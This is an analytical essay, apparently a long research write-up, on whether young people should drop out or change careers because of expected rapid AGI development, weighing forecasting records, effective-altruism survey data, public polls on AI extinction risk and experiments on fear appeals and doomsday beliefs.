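*How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development* is a post by an undergraduate who was due to graduate in 2028 and was "highly considering" dropping out. It cites a prediction market that gave AGI a 48% chance of arriving before 2028. At that value of q, the gain need only be about 1.1 times the loss to justify leaving. That seems a fairly strong case, though the student also worried that computer science graduates would face a very competitive job market, and leaving college would help with that only if the student had something better to go to.

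G depends on whether the student can find useful work, as well as on how important AGI is. AGI could be the most important event in history and G could still be zero, if the student leaves and can't find anything useful to do. Suppose that a useful job now would do 20 times as much good as the loss from leaving, and that the student has a one in ten chance of getting such a job. Then G is twice L, and q has to be above 33%. If the chance of getting a job is one in 20, q has to be above 50%. If the chance is one in ten but somebody else would have done 90% of the work, q has to be above 83%. A student who spends months refining a forecast of AGI, and an afternoon on whether anyone would hire them, would do better to spend more of that time on the second question.

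Students can also reduce L by taking a leave of absence instead of withdrawing. In a discussion on the LessWrong forum, *Less Wronger Numb89's Shortform*, someone advising a student who was thinking of leaving university over AI pointed out that many universities let people take a break and come back. If a leave halves the loss, the gain at q = 30% has to be only 1.17 times the original loss instead of 2.33. A leave sacrifices little of the gain, so it is usually a better gamble than withdrawing for good. The same adviser worried that people would drop out because of the *AI 2027* scenario, regret it when the prediction failed, and create a scandal about "how cult-like we are".

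Students who stay in college do not necessarily lose time. In *College life with short AGI timelines*, a Canadian computer science graduate who expected AGI soon looked back and worried somewhat that focusing on AI safety directly would have been better, but thought much of the mathematics had been valuable. The choice between leaving and staying matters less when a degree teaches what the work requires.

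### What the forecasting record changes

People used to dismiss predictions about AI because earlier ones had been too optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016), a study for Open Philanthropy, examined past forecasts partly to find out whether people should correct for repeated hype. Since then, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and again in 2023.

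In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a year and a half of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and by September it had reached 94%.

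The exceptions were mostly the heads of AI companies, who were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Even the scenario in *AI 2027*, which many people thought absurdly fast, has held up fairly well. Events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as it described.

Anyone still using a value of q from 2022 should therefore raise it, probably by a lot. It's less clear that a forecast from late 2026 needs a further correction, because good forecasters have noticed their mistakes too. Todd says he had corrected two of his by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts for 2025 were already close on most tests. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath and 60% on simple computer tasks, and the results were 40.7% and 72.6%. The one big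 miss was Cybench, where they were 20 points too low. Correcting forecasts like these again would count the same surprises twice.

The record also mostly covers test scores, time horizons and revenue, whereas q is about AGI. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. AI can improve at mathematics much faster than forecast and still leave most jobs largely unchanged, at least for a while. A student who fears that AI will soon do the research they hope to do has good reason for a high q, but the record so far gives less support to one who expects ordinary graduate jobs to disappear before they leave college.

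Past accuracy doesn't clearly show whose long-range estimates to trust, either. Superforecasters did worst in Todd's comparison. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people's 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. The tournament covered several dangers besides AI, so the two results don't contradict each other.

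People should also be unsure of their estimate of q. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On a question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no more than half could have contained any one answer. Someone who says q is 30% would often do better to say it is between 20% and 50%. For leaving university to break even, the gain would have to be four times the loss if q is 20%, and equal to the loss if q is 50%.

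Even if the evidence persuades a student to raise their estimate of the chance that AGI arrives soon from 30% to 50%, the gain from starting early still has to be at least as large as the loss, and the forecasting record doesn't show what a particular 19-year-old would do with the extra time. Faster progress might reduce the gain. If AGI is two years away, a beginner has two years to become useful while competing with AI systems that are learning the same work. On the other hand, some jobs need little training, and an early start in those could be worth more than ever. Todd's advice that young people should mostly prepare for a somewhat later arrival is fundamentally a judgement about the size of this gain, G.

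### Who gains and who pays

The long shot in the first example is much less of a gamble for a large group than for one person. If 100 people take the risky path and their chances are independent, together they do about 229 units of good on average, compared with 100 in safe jobs. There is an 87% chance that at least one of them succeeds, and one success is enough for the group to do more good than it would in safe jobs. 80,000 Hours likewise argues that if thousands of its readers took on projects with a one in ten chance of success, hundreds would succeed.

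A funder or a movement can look at the total, but each member of the group has only one career. About 98 of them end up with the disappointing outcome, along with any lost income and a gap in their CV, and the two successes don't help them financially. Someone who cares only about the total should accept this, but most people also care how their own lives go, and they are entitled to.

Pooling risks also depends on their being independent, which they often aren't. If 100 students each try a different research idea, some will probably succeed. But if they all leave university because they expect AGI by 2029, they will all be wrong if it comes in 2040. A movement whose members read the same forecasts therefore gets much less protection from its size than it would if their risks were independent.

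Recruiters' interests can differ from those of the people they recruit, even when the recruiters are honest. As Richard Ngo observed, each employer has a reason to encourage as many applicants as it can, and it can stop reading applications when it has too many. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* makes a similar point about career advisers. They can easily count how many people they have encouraged to apply, but they don't bear the consequences of failed attempts, and nobody collects the data that would show whether they encouraged too many.

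The essay's main character is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about 10% of her income to charity and has saved enough to spend six months looking for AI safety work. While she searches, she earns nothing and stops donating. Given the essay's illustrative figures and a heavy-tailed distribution of talent, the field does best when about 11,600 people try. But each extra attempt to get a job costs Alice only about $690, and she values getting one highly, so people like her keep entering until there are more than 178,000. This is too many for the field, even though nobody has deceived them and they have worked out their own chances correctly.

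This counts against critics who assume that risk-takers must have been badly advised. It doesn't vindicate the field either, because the 11,600 excludes what applicants themselves lose when they fail. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* counts the donations that people like Alice stop making as a loss to the field, but leaves out their lost wages. Including those wages would make the best number of applicants even lower. The figures are based on a mid-career donor, and the essay accepts that the gamble is better for young people, who have less to give up, but many young people also have no savings.

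Employers also added to the confusion over talent gaps. In a survey quoted in *Replaceability concerns and possible responses*, effective altruist organisations rated their shortage of talent at 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4 and their shortage of money at 1.5. A reader who sees those scores without learning how specific the missing skills are will apply with too high an expectation of being hired.

When 80,000 Hours apologised for its earlier message about replaceability, it worried that the message had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, "ironically, including at 80,000 Hours". The correction was therefore in its interest as an employer, though its reasons are good and it may still be right. But the original error had pushed people away from these jobs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-interest has always shaped the advice.

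### How much morality can ask

Even if a risky career would do the most good in expectation, it is debatable whether anyone is obliged to choose it. In his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", Singer argues that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He also gives a weaker version, which requires them to act only if they would sacrifice nothing morally significant. A degree or a few years of salary is morally significant, so the weaker version may not require anyone to give it up. The stronger version could, because hardly anything in one person's life is as morally important as a real reduction in the chance of human extinction.

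Singer's example of the drowning child is less helpful for judging a career choice that is unlikely to succeed. The passer-by can see the child and will almost certainly save it. A student who leaves university for AI safety is more like someone who wades into 50 ponds in the dark, one of which may contain a child, while other people on the bank are offering to go in. Singer's argument that other people's failure to help doesn't reduce anyone's duty was about people who stand by, whereas in AI safety the next applicant is often eager to take the job.

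The philosopher Susan Wolf criticized the ideal behind such demands in "Moral Saints" (1982). She imagined a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, and argued that it would be neither especially rational nor desirable to become such a person. Someone who spends every hour helping others has no time to read novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand, and such activities are part of a good life. Wolf thought that morality is only one of the standards by which people can reasonably judge a life, but she did not propose making morality itself less demanding.

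A defender of risky careers can accept most of Wolf's argument, since taking one gamble doesn't make anyone a moral saint and an AI safety researcher can still have other interests, such as playing the oboe. The argument has more force against advice that treats every competing consideration as an excuse. It also gives young people a reason other than selfishness for turning down the career with the highest expected value.

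Bernard Williams objected that judging choices only by their consequences neglects integrity. In his best-known example, a chemist called George opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take it, so he should accept if only consequences count. Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's relation to his own deepest commitments and treated him as merely a means of producing good or bad results. In another example, Jim can save 19 people by killing one who would die anyway. Williams thought Jim probably should do it, but objected to any theory that makes the choice look easy.

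MacAskill replied that young people choosing a career are often unlike George, because they haven't yet formed deep commitments and are still deciding what sort of person to be. This is true of many 19-year-olds and weakens the objection from integrity. But it also means that the adviser is helping to form the commitments the student will later use to judge the advice. Someone who is still working out what they care about has a good reason to avoid choices that are hard to reverse.

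He also limited his paper to what a person has most *altruistic* reason to do, and left open how much sacrifice morality requires. Readers can overlook that limit. The economist Tyler Cowen told MacAskill on *Conversations with Tyler* that purely utilitarian advice is very hard to give to individuals, because they are "necessarily partial". They have parents, friends and projects, which a ranking of careers by impact isn't meant to include.

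### Backup plans and spreading the risk

Even someone who ignores all of that and cares only about impact has reasons to be careful. Exhausted people do less good, and some stop altogether. In the first example, one attempt has a 2% chance of the big success, while three independent attempts have a combined chance of nearly 6%. A person who wrecks their health or finances on the first attempt gives up most of that combined chance. For this reason, 80,000 Hours tells ambitious readers to "stay in the game" and to build up savings, skills and good health before taking large risks.

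MacAskill discussed burnout in 2013, mainly as a risk for people in lucrative jobs they hated. He suggested that they join a community of like-minded people or spend holidays visiting the projects their donations supported. He also thought burnout didn't affect the core of his argument, since it would make a career worse only through some people's weakness of will. That may be fair when ranking careers in the abstract, but a particular person's decision should account for the chance of burning out as well as the chance of success.

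Backup plans can make a risky career much safer without reducing its potential benefits. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Bill Gates, who left Harvard to start Microsoft but kept the option of going back, and came from a well-off family. He therefore took less risk than people who copy him without a place to return to. If readers can't reduce the personal risk to an acceptable level, 80,000 Hours says they should drop the option and try something else.

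*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* recommends trying tests that take little time or money before more demanding ones. People can apply for a few jobs while still employed, or ask a funder for a career transition grant. A grant reduces the financial cost of trying, and a refusal is a reason to lower one's estimate of the chance of success. The essay advises people who are refused a grant not to quit their jobs. Funders make mistakes, but they have seen far more applicants than any applicant has.

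A community can also spread the risk deliberately. This works better if the people who take the biggest risks are those who can best cope with failure. Someone with savings and a profession can try a doubtful research idea for a year, while a student finishes a degree and a colleague with children keeps a salaried job and donates. Members can also plan for different AGI arrival dates, so that some of them are ready whenever it comes. Those who benefit from this shared risk-taking can pay for part of the losses through decent salaries, longer contracts and help for people whose projects fail. The more of the losses they cover, the more attractive a risk that is good for the group becomes to the person taking it.

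## Surveys of who enters the field and what influenced them

The EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two, gives the fullest picture of who effective altruists are. The latest results are from late 2024, when 2,078 people took part. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) invited anyone "at all engaged with the EA community, however loosely", so the respondents selected themselves. Far fewer people took part than in 2022, and the number who answered the question about gender fell 41%, from 3,245 to 1,916.

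Rethink Priorities doesn't know how closely its sample resembles the movement, because nobody has a list of effective altruists. It suspects that less engaged people are less likely to answer. It also couldn't match roughly three-quarters of the 2022 respondents to a response in 2024. Some had probably left the movement, while others skipped the survey or gave a different email address. The unmatched respondents could easily include a student who left college for AI safety in 2022, found no work and went home, or someone who lost interest and is doing very well in another career.

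### Older than the stereotype

The average respondent in 2024 was 32.4 years old, up from 27.4 in 2014. About 57% worked full time and 23% were students, some of whom also had jobs. The share of students had fallen since 2022. Some of the rise in age comes from the same people getting older, but newcomers are older too. The average age at which people got involved rose from about 25 in the early years to about 28 recently.

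The typical member of the movement is now in their thirties, so critics who picture a movement of undergraduates are out of date. Their concern about recruitment still has some basis, because half of the respondents had become involved by the age of 24, when many people are choosing a degree or a first job and career advice matters most.

Respondents' plans don't look especially reckless. When Rethink Priorities asked about their main career strategy, 18.5% chose research, 15% chose earning to give (up from 10.2% in 2022), and 14% were still deciding. On a separate question about their main approach to doing good, 28.7% said working full time on an important cause, 26.5% said giving to effective charities, and 26% said building skills to use later. Giving and building skills, which together account for more than half of the sample, don't require anyone to quit a job or leave a degree. Full-time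 work on a cause was much more common among highly engaged respondents (42.4%) than among the less engaged (11.7%).

The survey is less useful for judging how much risk people took. Nearly 30% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the top 25, which suggests that many have good alternatives if AI safety doesn't work out. But the question was about attendance, so the answers don't distinguish graduates from dropouts. After the results came out, a reader who worried that people with money might be setting norms about risk for newcomers without any asked Rethink Priorities to add questions about income and financial stability. Rethink Priorities liked the idea. Until it has those answers, the survey can't show whether the people who recommend bold careers had enough money to fail at one.

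These figures also cover people who work on malaria or farm animals, and they miss AI safety staff who want nothing to do with effective altruism. Surveys of fellowship alumni focus more closely on AI safety, but they only include people who got a place.

### What people credit

Among respondents who named at least one important factor in getting involved in effective altruism, 59% named 80,000 Hours, compared with about 20% in 2014 and 2015. Personal contact with effective altruists came second, at 45%, followed by the charity evaluator GiveWell at 34%. Almost a quarter of the newest joiners had first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours.

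Respondents could choose as many influences as they liked and chose nearly four on average, so the 59% figure shows that 80,000 Hours has a lot of influence for one organisation, but not that it recruited 59% of the movement. 80,000 Hours had also referred 18.5% of all respondents to the survey, which could have inflated its score. When Rethink Priorities excluded those respondents, the figure fell only to 53%.

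Rethink Priorities also read 1,196 accounts of how people first came across effective altruism. In 31% of them, someone was actively promoting it, for example through an advertisement or a campus group. In another 24%, the person had found something effective altruists made, such as a book or an article. The remaining 45% involved neither, and included people who had heard about it from a friend or read about it in the news.

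Personal contact seems to matter most for the people who get most involved. About 61% of highly engaged respondents said it was important in getting them involved, compared with 27% of the less engaged. The gap for 80,000 Hours was only six points. Richard Ngo similarly recalled picking up his beliefs about AI safety jobs from the students around him rather than from articles. But people who go to more events also meet more effective altruists, so some of the contact may result from their involvement.

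Another question asked what had the largest positive influence on people's ability to do good over the past year. Personal contacts came first, with 42%, and 80,000 Hours second, with 34%. Respondents had no way to report negative influences, such as bad advice that had wasted a year of their time.

### How 80,000 Hours measures its own effect

In its 2022 user survey, 80,000 Hours asked which other organisations, people or books had influenced respondents' career plans, and which had influenced them most. It also asked about their situation when 80,000 Hours influenced them, to judge whether they would have joined the effective altruism movement anyway. Of those who answered, 61% said 80,000 Hours had influenced their careers more than any other resource connected with effective altruism. But the same percentage had heard of effective altruism before they came across 80,000 Hours, so it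 did not introduce most of them to the movement.

Only 18% of these users were between 18 and 24, and 47% were between 25 and 34. About 5% had no education beyond high school completed or in progress. This is a rough upper limit on the share who had left a first degree and not returned, since it also includes people who never started one.

The organisation advertised the survey in its newsletter, on its podcast and on social media. It also emailed everyone it had advised, people whose career changes staff had already scored, and people from an internal list of "wins", who had said the organisation helped them get a particular job. Team leaders sent personal messages to people their programmes had affected. This is a sensible way to collect success stories and learn from them, but it can't show what share of readers benefited.

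80,000 Hours also wrote to some people whose applications for advice it had rejected and to people who had sent positive or negative feedback. The published summary doesn't mention anyone who was harmed, but it may omit reports of harm. 80,000 Hours prepared it for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and online forum, and included only results relevant to the Centre.

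In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours mostly counted services and placements. In 2024 it received 9,444 applications for advice and held 1,317 calls, which users rated 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness. It knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through its job board that year, and thought the true number could be up to three times as high. Some of these opportunities were volunteer projects or grants. It also had more than 560,000 newsletter subscribers, but what happened to a typical reader is unknown.

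The review gives its method for judging counterfactual impact for only one programme, which sends employers lists of promising candidates. From 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 hires in which its search had made some difference. It described the 15 hires from the first part of 2025 as people taking roles that "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled", but its evidence was only that, in each case, the employer had not been considering the candidate and the candidate hadn't applied by another route. That is good evidence that the employer would have missed this person, but it might have filled the role with someone else.

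This method doesn't measure what candidates gave up. Someone who resigns, applies for a year and then returns to their old profession with less money appears in the figures as neither a placement nor a loss. Because the review lists successes, it can't settle an argument about failures. 80,000 Hours was open about the review's slant, explaining that keeping the text short made it "more positively framed than it otherwise would be".

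80,000 Hours could learn much more without much work. Thousands of people apply for its advice each year, and most don't get a call. It could survey a random sample of applicants three years later, asking what they had left behind, what they now earned and whether they regretted it. Comparing people who narrowly got a call with people who narrowly missed one would also give a better estimate of what the advice changed.

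### Persuasion or selection

*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) reported that about 70% of respondents considered AI risk a top or near-top priority. Highly engaged respondents rated it higher than less engaged ones, who gave more weight to climate change and global poverty. Moss and Schmiess had found in the 2020 survey that support for causes aimed at the long-term future rose with engagement. At first, the link between engagement and concern about AI looks like evidence that the movement persuades people to worry about it.

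Engagement was also the strongest predictor of people's priorities in a model that included age, gender, ethnicity, year of joining and student status. Pedersen, Moss and Ballan report in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that demographic differences were small by comparison. There is therefore little sign that AI appeals especially to the movement's youngest members.

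Persuasion would explain the pattern. Someone might join to support malaria prevention, spend three years among people who worry about AI, and come to agree with them. The same pattern could also appear without anyone changing their mind, if people who already put AI first were more likely to become highly engaged. Suppose 100 people join, and 40 of them already put AI first. If AI offers more jobs and training places than other causes, perhaps 30 of those 40 will become highly engaged, compared with 15 of the other 60. Two-thirds of the highly engaged members will then put AI first, compared with 18% of the rest.

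The same effect can occur if people who think the movement overemphasises AI gradually stop taking part. A job can also change a person's engagement score. Rethink Priorities mentions working at an organisation aligned with effective altruism in its description of high engagement, and applying for career coaching in its description of the next level down. Someone who was already worried about AI may therefore become "highly engaged" by taking a job at such an organisation.

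Temperament is another possible explanation. Pedersen and Moss found that people who gave AI a high priority were also more comfortable backing long shots, more willing to risk having no impact, and less inclined to defer to mainstream experts. Such people might be drawn to AI safety and take more career risks than most, with or without effective altruism.

Separating these explanations would require following the same people from before they joined, including those who later left. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* took a step in that direction by looking at how members' preferences had changed since joining. It also warned readers not to infer too strong a link between involvement and priorities, partly because the survey might miss other influences. AI itself is an obvious one. Members' average rating of AI risk rose again between 2022 and 2024, as chatbots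 became part of ordinary life, and some members would surely have become more worried without the movement's influence.

### Millions of worried people

Many Americans with no connection to effective altruism now tell pollsters they share its main fear, that AI will destroy humanity. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely this was to happen at some point in the future. Twenty per cent said very likely and 34% said somewhat likely, for a total of 53% after rounding. The published results show no "not sure" answer for this question, so some people without an opinion may have chosen one of the other answers.

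Other answers in the poll suggest that many people hadn't thought very hard about it. Only 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, which is lower than the share who thought it would probably destroy humanity. Also, 61% thought AI would likely never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it would likely become too intellectually advanced for people to control, so at least 24% must have said both.

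Question wording also changes the result a great deal. Two months earlier, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% chose AI, which came behind nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. Among people under 30, 21% chose it.

Concern about AI remained high in the autumn of 2026, after a series of public warnings from people in the industry. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Seeing a moderate risk or being concerned about a potential threat is much weaker than expecting AI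 to destroy humanity. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which suggests that most were not convinced it would kill them.

Politics seems to affect these answers too. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives. Both groups saw the same advances in AI, so people were probably taking some cues from others who shared their politics.

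Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, provides the best measure of how little expecting extinction from AI changes voters' priorities. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters around the start of June, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all those polled named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

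Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. An October 2025 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) is consistent with this, as 48.6% of Americans considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American. The share of people who said they had never used AI tools also fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Using a chatbot is a poor test of whether someone's concern about AI is sincere, though, since AI safety researchers use them all the time.

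Most people who say that AI will probably end humanity evidently carry on with their work as usual. A quarter of American voters say this, which is tens of millions of people, while the whole AI safety field employs a few thousand worldwide. Critics who blame alarming messages alone for drastic career decisions have to explain why the same messages have so little effect on almost everyone else.

People who change careers probably believe something more specific than what they tell a pollster. They may expect AGI within a few years instead of "at some point", and think that their own work could help. They may also have friends who made the same move, and know of a fellowship that would pay them to try. Effective altruism can supply all of these. The polls therefore weaken the claim that frightening talk alone pushes people into risky choices, but a better version of the criticism could still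 be true, which is that the movement leads people to act on a common worry that most people do little about.

These polls also can't rule out that alarm strongly affects a few people. A poll of 1,770 adults includes perhaps 200 of college age. If one in a thousand Americans of that age had left college because of AI, the poll would most likely have included none of them.

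## Experiments on alarming messages and belief in catastrophe

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to receive AI safety career messages and then tracked their career choices. The closest experiments either test a different message or measure something well short of a career decision.

### Career advice given at random

The two closest trials come from Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*. In the second half of 2020, 134 people applied for a one-hour advice call, similar to those 80,000 Hours offers, and 321 applied for a nine-week online course on helping animals, effective altruism and career planning. The organisation invited a random half of each group. Six months later it surveyed both halves about their attitudes, career plans and other changes since applying.

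Attitudes hardly changed. Animal Advocacy Careers found tentative signs of benefit on other measures, but when Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with different methods, none of the differences was statistically significant. Rejected applicants were also less likely to answer the second survey, so the remaining respondents in the two groups were no longer strictly comparable. The organisation then checked applicants' jobs on LinkedIn, which avoids that problem, and found the results promising. But its ratings were subjective, and most people had probably not had time to act on a new plan.

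The trials were also small. Even if everyone had answered, the trial of advice calls could reliably have detected only an effect of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) or more, which is a lot to expect from an hour's conversation. These applicants had asked for advice and already wanted to help animals, and they weren't being told that they had only a few years to act. The results make it unlikely that such advice transforms most applicants' plans within six months. They can't rule out that it leads one applicant in 50 to take a very different path, and the criticism of effective altruism could be right even if only a few people are affected in this way.

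### Reading about extinction

Researchers have tested alarming messages about AI on much larger samples, but they have mostly measured opinions. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in online experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more.

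This supports the first link in the critics' argument, since even a few headlines can raise concern about AI catastrophe. It is little evidence for the next link, that concern leads to career choices. A student who becomes slightly more worried after reading a headline hasn't chosen a career, and the worry may be gone by the following week. The finding that one concern doesn't crowd out another is also about opinions, and it doesn't show the same for careers, since people can't easily work full time on two problems at once.

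Experts may be harder to persuade. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly gave each of them one of four texts. Three were warnings: a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by the technologist Bill Joy, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

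Participants' answers shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and the vivid scenario did no better than the magazine article. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a small or moderate effect. Still, the study is some evidence against the idea that one frightening essay easily converts people who know the subject. First-year students know much less about it and may be easier to persuade.

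Two other tests came closer to asking what people would do. In a pilot study reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 people short explanations of AI risk and found that they became more concerned and more supportive of regulation. Wilson was arguing for more outreach of this kind. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the message is about losing work, relationships or mental health.

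Both tests measured political support, which respondents can express with almost no sacrifice. But if nearer harms move people more than extinction does, a student who gives up a conventional career over AI may be reacting mainly to the fear that there will be no graduate jobs. Economists have begun to test that possibility. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*, a trial registered for the second half of 2026, randomly gives people different information about AI's effects on the labour market and measures which fields they then prefer. The trial doesn't mention catastrophe, so critics shouldn't attribute any effect it finds to talk of extinction.

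### Whether fear leads to action

Psychologists have studied fear appeals for decades, mostly in public health. These messages stress the harm that will come to people who ignore their advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by 0.29 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 61% of people who saw the frightening message would score above the comparison group's average, instead of the 50% expected if the message had no effect.

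This effect is modest, and much smaller than the effect on fear itself. In the 71 samples where fear was measured, the messages raised it by one standard deviation. Most frightened people evidently don't change much. Across the 21 samples comparing moderately frightening messages with very frightening ones, there was no difference in effect, although the estimate was imprecise. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, so it would be wrong to tell critics that alarm simply makes people stop paying attention.

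The effect size of fear appeals was 0.43 when the message also assured people that the recommended action would work or that they could do it, and 0.21 when it did neither. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated these two assurances in a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons, about half of them with people aged 18 to 22. Fear appeals were more effective when they told people that the action works, but telling people that they could do it made no clear difference.

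A career adviser who says that AI could kill everyone, and that the right job would reduce the danger, combines fear with the assurance that seems to matter. This may help explain why many people tell pollsters they expect a catastrophe but do nothing about it, while some who meet effective altruists change careers. 80,000 Hours also warns that the jobs are very competitive, which might discourage readers. Bigsby and Albarracín found only ten comparisons in which a frightening message cast doubt on people's ability to follow its advice. The effect in those comparisons was just 0.09, but ten are too few to show that the doubt reduced it.

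Fear appeals were also about twice as effective for actions people take once (0.43), such as getting vaccinated, as for those they have to repeat (0.21), such as exercising. Nobody has tested whether this pattern holds for careers. If it does, alarm could be better at getting a student to withdraw from university, which is a single action, than at keeping them going through the years of daily work it takes to become a useful researcher.

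The effects on career choices are probably weaker, however. A vaccination is cheap, quick and known to protect the person who gets it, whereas a career in AI safety requires a large commitment and makes almost no difference to the person's own chance of surviving. Environmental messages are a closer match, because one person's efforts hardly reduce the danger to that person. In Bigsby and Albarracín, environmental messages had an effect size of 0.06, compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer.

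The experiments provide little evidence about sustained exposure. In about 80% of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues classified by timing, researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message. Effects weren't clearly weaker in the few samples measured more than two weeks later, but the message was still a leaflet or a film. A student in a campus group may hear the same warning every week for three years from people they like and admire, and may see some of those people change their own plans.

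### Money now or after the end of the world

Long exposure of this kind is easier to find in religion. Harold Camping, who ran the large Christian radio network Family Radio, predicted that God would take the saved to heaven on May 21, 2011, and that everyone left behind would face months of horror before the world was destroyed that October. In the two weeks before May 21, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues tested whether his followers really believed him, and reported the results in *The Economics of Faith* (2012).

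The economists recruited 23 followers outside Camping's Bible study and, for comparison, 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a judgement day but don't claim to know when. Each person chose privately between $5 immediately and amounts up to $500 payable in four weeks. The median Adventist was willing to wait for $7. Of the 23 followers, 22 preferred the $5 even to $500, and the other wanted at least $200 to wait.

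The choices show roughly how certain the followers were. Let p be the probability that a person gives to life going on as usual, and d the discount people normally apply to money they must wait four weeks for. Then $5 now is worth the same as a later amount v when

5 = d × p × v.

The Adventists' $7 implies that d is 5 ÷ 7, or about 0.71. If someone finds $5 now at least as good as $500 later, p is at most 5 ÷ (0.71 × 500), or 1.4%. The typical follower was therefore at least 98.6% sure that the world as they knew it was about to end.

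Belief in catastrophe can govern real choices even when nobody is watching, but its effect depends heavily on certainty. By the same formula, a person who gave the prophecy a 50% chance should have accepted $14 after the date, and one who gave it a 5% chance should have accepted about $7.40, hardly more than an Adventist would. Few people in AI safety are nearly as sure of disaster as Camping's followers were, and almost none would name a day. Someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe spread over several decades has little reason to treat next year's money as worthless.

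The comparison has other limits. Augenblick and colleagues didn't assign anyone to listen to Camping, so their experiment can't show whether his broadcasts created the belief or attracted people who were already inclined towards it. About half of the people they approached declined after reading the consent form. The followers gave up a chance of some money, not a degree, although several said they were also making larger financial decisions because of the date. They also thought nothing could prevent the end, whereas people usually enter AI safety because they think catastrophe is still avoidable, and anyone who became certain of doom would lose the main reason for taking the job.

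Within hours of the predicted moment, Camping's followers on an internet forum were proposing new times, first midnight in Jerusalem and then an hour later to allow for daylight saving. Critics who compare AI safety to a doomsday movement might see a parallel, since 80,000 Hours has also moved its date for AGI, but it never treated the earlier date as certain. A better test of whether people in AI safety resemble Camping's followers would be to offer them similar bets on AGI, with dates a few years apart, and compare their choices with what they say.

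### Candid descriptions of the job

If alarm draws people towards AI safety, an honest account of the work might help them decide whether it suits them. Employers have tried something similar with realistic job previews, which tell applicants about the good and bad parts of a job before they accept it. Jean Phillips's 1998 meta-analysis of 40 studies found that previews hardly changed how many applicants dropped out during recruitment and slightly reduced how many people later left the job.

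These results suggest that employers lose little by being honest, but that a few candid paragraphs won't deter many people who have already decided to apply. They don't apply very well to a student considering AI safety, because the previews described a specific job that the applicant had a fair chance of getting. The student's greatest risk is getting no job at all, so a useful preview would have to include the rejection rate, how long people search and what happens to those who give up.

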